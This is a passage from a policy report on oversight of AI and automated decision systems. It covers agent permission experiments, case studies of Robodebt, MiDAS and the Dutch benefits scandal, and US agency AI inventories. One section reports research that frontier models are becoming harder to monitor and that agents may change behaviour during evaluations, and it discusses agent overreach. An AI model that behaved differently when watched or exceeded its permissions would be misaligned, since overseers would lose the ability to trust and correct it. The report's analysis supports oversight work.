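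*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers some support for Phogat. In its experiment, participants worked through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some approved actions individually, while others first wrote four permission rules. In the first randomised sample, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions individually, though the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and security specialists might write better ones. Eighteen actions are also too few to cause the fatigue that comes with hundreds of requests, so the experiment tested individual approval under favourable conditions.

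Many companies that build agents have compromised by having them pause before consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major platforms on which agents then wait for a recorded human decision. It also reports signs that approving individual actions is already straining reviewers. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. For Dana's agency, this approach would mean requiring roughly the approvals in the table and randomly checking everything else.

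### Monitoring the models inside agents

Rojas's plan also depends on monitoring still working as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable (frontier) models are becoming harder to monitor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

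An agency should therefore be cautious about extending an agent's permissions on the basis of good behavior in a trial. Limits outside the model become more valuable, since an agent that cannot make payments will not make a wrong one, even when no one is monitoring it.

The institute had warned in May that oversight was likely to get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, the paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that made this forecast, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, a literature review and internal analysis. The experts could help identify the risk, but tests of the models were needed to show that it was materialising. The German officials' ideas about control interfaces need a similar test. Researchers could give caseworkers the same agent with the same planted errors, show half the caseworkers technical requests and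 the other half plain-language ones, and compare the two groups' hit rates and false override rates.

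## What inquiries found after government systems failed

Inquiries can often demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so they can uncover facts that few officials would volunteer in an interview, for example that their department had hidden legal advice. Inquiries, audits and court cases have examined three large failures: Robodebt, which claimed back supposed welfare overpayments in Australia; MiDAS, which accused people in Michigan of unemployment fraud; and the Dutch tax authority's pursuit of parents who received childcare benefits.

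### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office holds employers' records of what they paid, often as a single annual figure. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these records with the earnings recipients had reported and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

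Robodebt began with pilots in 2015. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate, so it made recipients do the checking. It sent them letters telling them to go online and explain the mismatch between the income they had reported and their employer's figure. If they didn't reply, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the pay evenly across every fortnight in the period the employer had given. If this average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the department claimed an overpayment, and it could add a 10% penalty.

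Suppose a student earns nothing for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then stops claiming, finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. For simplicity, assume the year has 26 fortnights and the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

| | Using her actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
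| Benefit she was entitled to | A$500 | A$100 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

With the penalty, the student would be billed A$5,720, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Dana's tool makes a similar mistake when it treats six weeks' pay as a normal month's pay.

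Cooperating did not necessarily help recipients. Some confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average it.

### The warnings about Robodebt

The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In 2014, its analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of these differences may have been small, but a figure that high called for more investigation. In the 2015 pilots, which covered 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Because debts were averaged when people did not respond, the pilot results suggested that most people would get an averaged debt.

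Officials drafted a brief on the pilot results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The online system went into full use in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the pilots or any user testing of the screens that recipients saw. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the system, had debts based on averaging.

The department designed the process to involve as few staff as possible. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. One of those officers, Colleen Taylor, warned her managers in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate debts properly. She emailed the head of the department in January 2017, and the Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

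In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, also warned that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet.

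The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Green argues that human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, and this outside investigation had the same effect.

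In 2016 and 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside several debts because an average alone could not prove that someone had been overpaid. The department corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling it had to follow. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody at Social Services had the advice finalised or acted on it.

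Two recipients forced the government to respond by going to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case and announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts solely from tax data. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

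Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under Robodebt, and the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings from Robodebt, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

### MiDAS and automatic accusations of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The system handled unemployment taxes and payments and decided whether people had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

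Claimants described the process in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The software looked for mismatches between their claims and employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, which could make it look as if they had worked while claiming benefits. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire and could issue a finding of fraud if they did not reply within ten days. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, wrote in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* that messages went to obscure online accounts, which people who had found a job and stopped claiming had little reason to check.

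Estimates of how many people the agency wrongly accused vary. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) covers October 2013 to August 2015. It also reports a 92% error rate, because only 8% of appeals ended with a finding of fraud. That rate covers only people who appealed, not everyone the agency accused.

A wider review by the agency avoids much of this problem. According to a 2018 *IEEE Spectrum* article, the agency found that 85% of 40,195 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 made with some staff involvement. That makes about 44,000 wrongful accusations, slightly more than the "up to 40,000" given in Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

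A simple test would have revealed errors this common. If 85% of automatic accusations were wrong, an official who checked 20 at random would have found about 17 mistakes. The agency also had a warning in the appeals. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. Some people took time off work for a fraud hearing, but the case was dismissed when they arrived.

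Many others could not appeal in time because, state auditors found, the agency had not given them adequate notice of the accusations in 2014. In autumn 2015, two years after the launch, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

A later audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency still had not programmed its fraud detection software correctly, even after adding staff. This time many of the errors favoured claimants. The agency had set penalties too low at least 49% of the time and may have failed to impose another $840 million.

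### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards childcare and pay part of the cost themselves. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance, and in the early years often checked only afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. In 2013 the media exposed a gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, and politicians demanded a tougher approach. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the authority then used a model trained on correct and incorrect applications to select suspicious ones, which officials checked by hand.

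A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare providers and the agencies that arranged childminders. When the team suspected a provider or agency, the authority could stop the allowance for all the parents who used it, sometimes before investigating any of them. Officials assumed, without data to support the figure, that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong.

The greatest harm came after a check, when officials could reclaim the entire year's allowance over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a family that received €10,000 but failed to pay €300 of its own share would have to repay the full €10,000, although it had already spent the money on childcare. In 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution in such cases, which in this example would have been €300.

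Families who could not afford this could ask for a personal repayment plan. But officials rejected about two-thirds of these requests because they decided that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, often without a second official checking the decision. A common reason was that the parents had been late to report that their childcare had stopped. The family in the example would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years. If the family didn't pay, the authority could seize its car or force the sale of its home.

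The model also discriminated. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) notes that postcodes can correlate with nationality, so removing nationality might not have solved the problem.

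In 2009, a government lawyer advised that the law allowed officials to reduce an allowance in proportion to the error, but considered the stricter reading "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading, which the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted for years. In 2014, officials warned a junior finance minister that full repayment could cause families serious financial problems, but the social affairs ministry opposed a change.

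In March 2017, an official wrote a memo arguing that some of the parents should be compensated, but it never reached the minister. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, but ministers regarded this as an isolated case. The authority had a financial reason to continue. Since 2013 it had received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

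The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019. In November, an advisory committee found institutional bias in the treatment of the families the Ombudsman had written about. The authority suspended forced collection the same month after pressure from parliament, and in December proportionate repayment replaced the "all or nothing" approach.

### Where each safeguard failed

| Safeguard | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
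|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet after lawyers had questioned it | The agency accused people of fraud without adequate notice | The law did not require full repayment, but the highest court accepted it until 2019 |
| Testing | Early analysis and pilots revealed serious problems, and officials went ahead | Checking 20 accusations could have revealed the high error rate | Officials had no data behind their assumption about guilty and innocent parents |
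| Review | The design avoided contact with staff | The software made many accusations alone | Officials checked cases, but treated parents with suspicion |
| Monitoring | Managers did not act on complaints, staff warnings or tribunal decisions | The appeals backlog passed 26,000 before the agency announced staff checks | Ministers treated evidence of a wider problem as isolated cases |
| Appeal | The department corrected single debts and continued averaging | Many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal | The authority handled objections slowly, and courts upheld its approach |

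All three systems also put the burden of proof on people who would struggle to meet it. Under Robodebt, the department asked people for payslips up to five years old, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The Michigan agency treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and Dutch officials thought it unlikely that parents could show their applications were in order.

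### Whether a better screen would have helped

In 2017, the minister responsible for Robodebt added a manual step before the department could calculate an averaged debt, but the department still used averaging in about 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. Even an official who could see the whole calculation might not have known what a person earned in each fortnight.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers could find out what people had earned by demanding records from employers. But the department could not review 866,857 cases that way and still make the savings it had promised. The Attorney-General's Department describes the scheme as a systemic failure on which individual rights of review "could make no impression". Only someone with the power to stop income averaging altogether could have prevented the failure, and several people who had that power, or had access to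 those who did, knew about the objections.

MiDAS provides the strongest evidence for human review. Accusations that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the software made alone, though other differences between the two groups of cases may explain part of the gap. The error rate with staff involved was still 44%, which is very high for accusations of fraud. Staff would probably have prevented more errors if their screens had shown weekly earnings and whether the claimant had opened the notice. The agency also needed a rule that a missed deadline does not prove dishonesty.

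The Dutch authority already had human reviewers. Better information might have helped them find more missing signatures and could have reduced discrimination in who was checked, but it could not have reduced how much a family had to repay once an official found an error. For that, reviewers needed permission to reclaim a fair amount. The government had rejected a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases, because it wanted the benefits system to run like a machine.

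Reviewers in the Dutch system and the later version of Robodebt lacked what Sterz and colleagues call the "causal power" to prevent the main harm, and savings targets made it harder for organisations to have "fitting intentions". The main fault in both cases was therefore in the policy and in how managers and ministers responded to warnings. MiDAS had a harsh policy and also lacked basic checks that a competent reviewer could have made.

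### How clear the warnings were at the time

Inquiries can make such warnings look more obvious than they were. Suppose a department receives 500 complaints and memos about its systems in a year, and ten of them identify a serious fault. The official who reads them has to pick out those ten from all 500, whereas investigators already know what went wrong and look mainly for the ten.

This defence is weaker for Robodebt's managers than for some Dutch officials. Robodebt officials who removed the word "averaging" from a proposal, or withheld advice from an investigator, must have understood at least part of the warning. In 2015, those Dutch officials could reasonably have believed that full repayment was lawful, because the highest court kept ruling that it was, though this did not make it fair.

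An inquiry's instructions also affect whom it finds at fault. The Dutch parliament asked its 2020 committee to examine ministers and the most senior officials, and excluded lower-ranking officials and the use of nationality in risk profiles, so the committee was much more likely to find failures of leadership than mistakes by caseworkers. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and the law", 2024), examined how the scandal could have happened. The evidence on MiDAS comes mostly from audits, lawsuits and critics of the agency, so it contains more about the errors than about what managers knew.

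Near misses rarely lead to an inquiry. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a disappointing pilot, and the public knows about it largely because the city shared its results with journalists. Other agencies may have received a warning like Taylor's and quietly fixed the problem. Without records of those cases, nobody can tell how often warnings work or whether the safeguards in the table usually fail together.

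### Compensation and reform by 2026

In June 2026 an Australian court approved a second class action settlement over Robodebt, bringing the scheme's cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due a share (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without an exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced someone's benefits. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

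In a sealed chapter, the Commission had also referred individuals for investigation. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government has since released the chapter and that the recommended investigations are complete.

Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action over false accusations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that the state would replace the technology.

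The Dutch government has struggled to establish whom it harmed. It has recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. At the standard €30,000 each, payments to 20,000 parents would total €600 million. Poor records may be partly responsible, since the 2020 inquiry found substandard information management in every ministry it examined. If a government cannot reconstruct its decisions, it has to either pay some people it did not harm or make real victims prove their case again.

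The Australian government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), fully or in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services. Several address the failures directly by calling for better ways for frontline staff to raise concerns, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials, and publication of significant first-level decisions. The commission also recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, but accepting a recommendation to consider a law does not commit a government to passing one.

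The proposed framework would cover automation of any kind and let independent experts examine "business rules and algorithms". This breadth matters because Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. Rules that apply only to machine learning, such as the US policy in M-25-21, would not cover such a system. They would cover a model like the one that selected Dutch parents for checks, but not the written rule that made a family repay a year's allowance because a signature was missing.

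## What inventories and watchdog reports show about compliance

Inquiries examine systems after they have failed. US federal agencies also publish AI use case inventories, so the public can see, before a system fails, whether an agency says it has the required safeguards. If Dana's agency were federal, it would have to list its scoring tool in its inventory.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists nine questions about safeguards that an agency must answer for each high-impact system in full use. Seven are multiple choice and cover whether the agency tested the system before deployment, completed an impact assessment, obtained an independent review, set up monitoring, trained the operators, has a fail-safe and offers an appeal process. The agency also describes the system's potential impacts in its own words and selects the ways it consulted users and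 the public. None of the questions cover how many cases the agency tested, how many errors it found or what reviewers do with wrong outputs.

Inventories leave some systems out. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit one. Other agencies can declare 20 common kinds of AI use, such as drafting documents or summarising long reports, in a single list, unless a particular use is high-impact. They can also withhold an entry from the public where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a breach of the law.

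### Agencies after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Later that month, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with the published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or had changed |
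|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Answers to all nine questions for 90 deployed high-impact systems | It had retired four other systems or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact system, which removes personal information | Its previous inventory gave no risk levels to compare |
| NASA | One high-impact system, with "proper guardrails" according to a spokesperson | Its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
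| State | Two high-impact systems with some of the safeguards | Neither entry described an appeal process, and the department had retired a third system |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed high-impact system | The system did not yet meet every requirement, and the agency had reclassified another |
| Energy | No deployed high-impact systems | It had reclassified both of the systems it had listed as high-impact |
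| General Services Administration | No system stopped for non-compliance | Its inventory gave no risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Everything about their safeguards |

The VA's record is the fullest, with ninety complete entries, and it covers systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But those entries do not cover systems that the department left out of the high-impact category. The VA's inspectors had found that the department did not treat two chatbots as high-impact, although staff used them to write notes about patients.

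NASA's inventory contradicts its spokesperson, and the inventory is more believable. An agency has a reason to claim it finished a review, but little reason to record a finished review as unfinished. The State Department's blank answer about an appeal process is harder to interpret, because the department may have a process that nobody entered in the form.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was among the agencies that missed the deadline, and its operations had been reduced for more than 50 days by a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a legal obligation, since agencies knew the date a year ahead. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024. The shutdown also cannot explain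 why the Department of Agriculture missed the deadline.

The April record is better evidence of how agencies reported than of how safely they used AI, because an agency may have done the compliance work without updating its inventory, or kept a tidy inventory while doing little of that work.

### Reclassification, waivers and retirement

An agency can comply without adding a safeguard to any system. It can decide that a system is not high-impact, waive a requirement or stop using the system.

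When an agency reclassifies a system, all the minimum practices no longer apply. Besides the written explanation to the chief AI officer, OMB requires the agency to publish a summary of the decision and its reasons, as far as law and policy allow. But OMB's guidance has no inventory field for those reasons, so a reader of the inventory may see only that the label has changed.

Some changes are probably corrections. The Energy Department reclassified two systems from its Oak Ridge laboratory, including Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant. Drafting an email with it would not normally decide anyone's rights. The EPA's system manages records, and the label alone does not show whether that work is equally harmless or could affect whether someone can obtain a document they need.

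Waivers have been rare. FedScoop describes only one, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the chief AI officer waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The tool didn't need the waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach.

Agencies have good reason to prefer reclassifying a system as not high-impact to seeking a waiver. A waiver covers only the practices it names, and the chief AI officer has to confirm it every year. Reclassification needs no such confirmation. A low number of waivers may therefore mean that agencies are following the required practices, or that they are reclassifying systems instead.

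Retiring a system that does not comply can be the intended result of the rules. Moving a system back to a pilot or to development also ends the duty to answer the nine questions. However, agencies need not explain in the inventory why a system stopped. It may have failed a test, lost its funding or been replaced. OMB's guidance requires agencies to list a retired system in one more annual inventory, after which they can drop it.

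These choices can improve an agency's compliance rate without making its remaining systems safer. Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact systems and six meet all the requirements, a rate of 60%. If it retires two of the others and reclassifies the other two, the rate rises to 100% because only the six compliant systems still count as high-impact. The retired systems can no longer harm anyone, but the reclassified ones still run with the same safeguards missing. Anyone judging the agency's compliance therefore has to track each system from one inventory to the next.

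### The Department of Homeland Security

DHS has reclassified and retired systems, including some that can affect whether officers question or detain someone. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 205 active uses in the department's January inventory. DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It labelled the other 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so it removed almost as many uses from the high-impact category as it kept.

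One of those 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from records such as warrants. DHS argues that the output is only an address and that officers check each lead before deciding what to do.

DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Officers use the app to photograph a person's face or capture their fingerprints and compare them with government records. In January, eight months after ICE started using it, the app's impact assessment and monitoring plans were unfinished. It also had no fail-safe and no appeal process for people it misidentified.

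The department published its next inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. The entry for Mobile Fortify, dated 12 June, now said that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). It gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE also said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. If CBP tested them only on posed photographs, the results, like NIST's mugshot scores, would be a poor guide to accuracy on pictures taken in the street.

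In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Anex-Ries asked what happened between April and July to systems with no recorded safeguards. The inventory cannot show whether DHS completed the missing work by 3 April and reported it late, or kept using non-compliant systems while completing it.

Other changes to entries are hard to explain. CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the answers it had already provided about safeguards. Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that when DHS lowers a system's risk level, "the file gets thinner". ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its answers too, all of which had read "in-progress". The ICE entry did not explain how the tool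 met the limits on a pilot's scale and duration.

Some revisions made the inventory more informative. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it considered an appeal process not applicable. ICE disclosed a translation tool for immigration interviews, along with its vendor, risks and precautions. According to the entry, the tool went into use in June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

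ICE retired two high-impact tools. It had used the "Hurricane Score" since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. The other tool, an AI that scored job applicants' résumés, had lasted only a few months. DHS published no reason for either retirement, so they may show that the rules worked or only that ICE no longer wanted the tools.

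Earlier audits had already cast doubt on DHS's records. In 2024, GAO checked two cybersecurity entries in the department's inventory and found that one was not AI. EconoTimes reports that the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that DHS had listed internally but left out of its public inventory without formal justification. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the inspector general credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance, but warned that weak governance increased the risk to people's safety and rights. In February 2026, GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information. This is an improvement in reporting, but GAO did not check the systems' accuracy.

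A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. According to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

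A waiver under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use it to avoid the seven minimum practices in M-25-21, which can only be waived separately under OMB's rules. The new power matters most for protections that exist only in DHS's directive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks a capable officer could still write a justification that explains away any conflict with other policies. ICE told Wilkinson that its use of AI is still subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. The article describes no case in which the officer has used the power.

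### Whether human review makes a tool low-impact

DHS usually justifies its exemptions by saying that the AI supports an officer, who then decides. M-25-21 partly supports this argument. AI counts as high-impact only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for the decision, and OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting that test. But OMB also states that a "high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight".

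These statements are compatible. What the reviewer relies on may decide the label, but the presence of a reviewer does not. If Dana's reviewer glances at the score of 35 and refuses, the score is a principal basis for the refusal, but it may not be if the reviewer first works out her income from the payslips. The phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so the score may still count if the reviewer relies equally on it and the payslips.

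The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, has applied this test in the most detail. In August, its director advised agencies that several common hiring tools are generally not high-impact, including tools that screen résumés, summarise candidates and, under some conditions, score them (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). OMB presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact, so an agency has to document why its own tool is not.

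According to Kupor, an official must independently review the underlying application, evaluate it against the requirements and justify the decision from that evidence. If officials merely sign off on the AI's output, or their written reasons just restate the AI's, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. This test is stricter than the one DHS's published reasons usually describe.

OPM aims to speed up hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* (Starr), the office's chief information officer writes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr argues that agencies had been too cautious because the employee who tries a new tool risks the blame while others get the benefit. Delay does harm, including to applicants who wait for an offer or give up.

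But meeting the conditions for an exemption takes up much of the time saved. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application, or 100 hours in total. Reading only a two-minute AI summary of each would take about 13 hours, but the summary would then largely determine the result. Checking the passages cited in each summary might take five minutes per application, or 33 hours. That would catch qualifications the AI invented but not ones it overlooked. The official could instead read in full the 250 applications that the AI would reject and check the cited passages in the other 150. This would protect the people with the most to lose, but it would take 75 hours, saving only a quarter of the time.

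Anex-Ries said OPM's memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). His main concern was that a tool can heavily influence who gets a job and still escape testing and monitoring. OPM points out that high-impact status would not ban such a tool.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes the broader argument that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues support this, since people judged the evidence less accurately when they saw a wrong AI rating beforehand. But an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. If any influence were enough, almost any AI that an official consulted would qualify,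 and OMB's footnote would have no purpose. Froude also writes as if DHS had exempted its immigration enforcement tools in general, but DHS classes Mobile Fortify and several others as high-impact.

Froude's example of surveillance towers is more persuasive. The towers scan the border, detect moving objects that are likely to be people and alert agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" to an item. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alert largely determines where they go, and no reviewer sees the people or vehicles that the software did not flag. DHS could reply that agents look at the person before arresting them. Whether the tower is high-impact then depends on whether sending armed agents to someone is itself an action with a significant effect. The same question arises for ELITE if officers go to a house because of the address it extracted.

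Agencies could test the claim that officials judge independently by hiding the AI's output in a random sample of cases. Suppose that, among applicants the AI recommends rejecting, officials reject 40% when the recommendation is hidden and 90% when it is shown. Showing the recommendation would then raise the rejection rate by 50 percentage points. If the figures were 88% and 90%, the officials' own judgement would account for nearly all the rejections. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it only slightly, so the claim can be plausible for some tools.

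Without such a test, the exemption is circular, because an agency avoids the duty to monitor a tool by asserting that its officials review the output independently, but it would need monitoring to find out whether they do. Kupor partly addresses this by asking for sampling and quality checks and suggesting that agencies reconsider an exemption if an audit shows that the review does not work. But the memo is guidance and adds no requirements to M-25-21, so an agency could adopt the exemption and skip the checks.

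### Ten military uses of AI

Because the Defense Department publishes no inventory, outside reviews are especially useful. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, lists agents and automatic target recognition among the uses. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also mentions a weapon project designed to counter camouflage.

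EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four also said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

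Where the answer was "did not know", another office may have had a monitoring plan, or the system may have been too early in development to need one. But if the people responsible for describing a system cannot say whether anyone will monitor it, they are unlikely to know whom to tell when its accuracy falls.

GAO says its sample of ten AI uses does not represent the department, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three uncertain respondents out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all uses. The respondents answered between June and August 2025, and some plans may have changed since, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

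Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force said vendors' models came with too little information about their data or algorithms, and that the Marine Corps said the department's tools for responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems. Teams could still test a model's outputs without access to its data. Those working on classified systems, however, would have to build substitutes for the missing tools or move secret information elsewhere.

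The Pentagon's central AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council through which the military services share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time.

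By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Its January 2026 strategy called for faster adoption and for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

### What a completed inventory field proves

A "yes" in an inventory proves that an agency made a public claim. Journalists, auditors and courts can later compare that claim with documents, and making it may prompt an official to ask whether the work exists. But the same answer can describe very different work, as it could for Dana's tool.

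| Question | What could justify a "yes" | What would matter to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agency tested the system? | A test on 300 old claims | Whether any had irregular pay |
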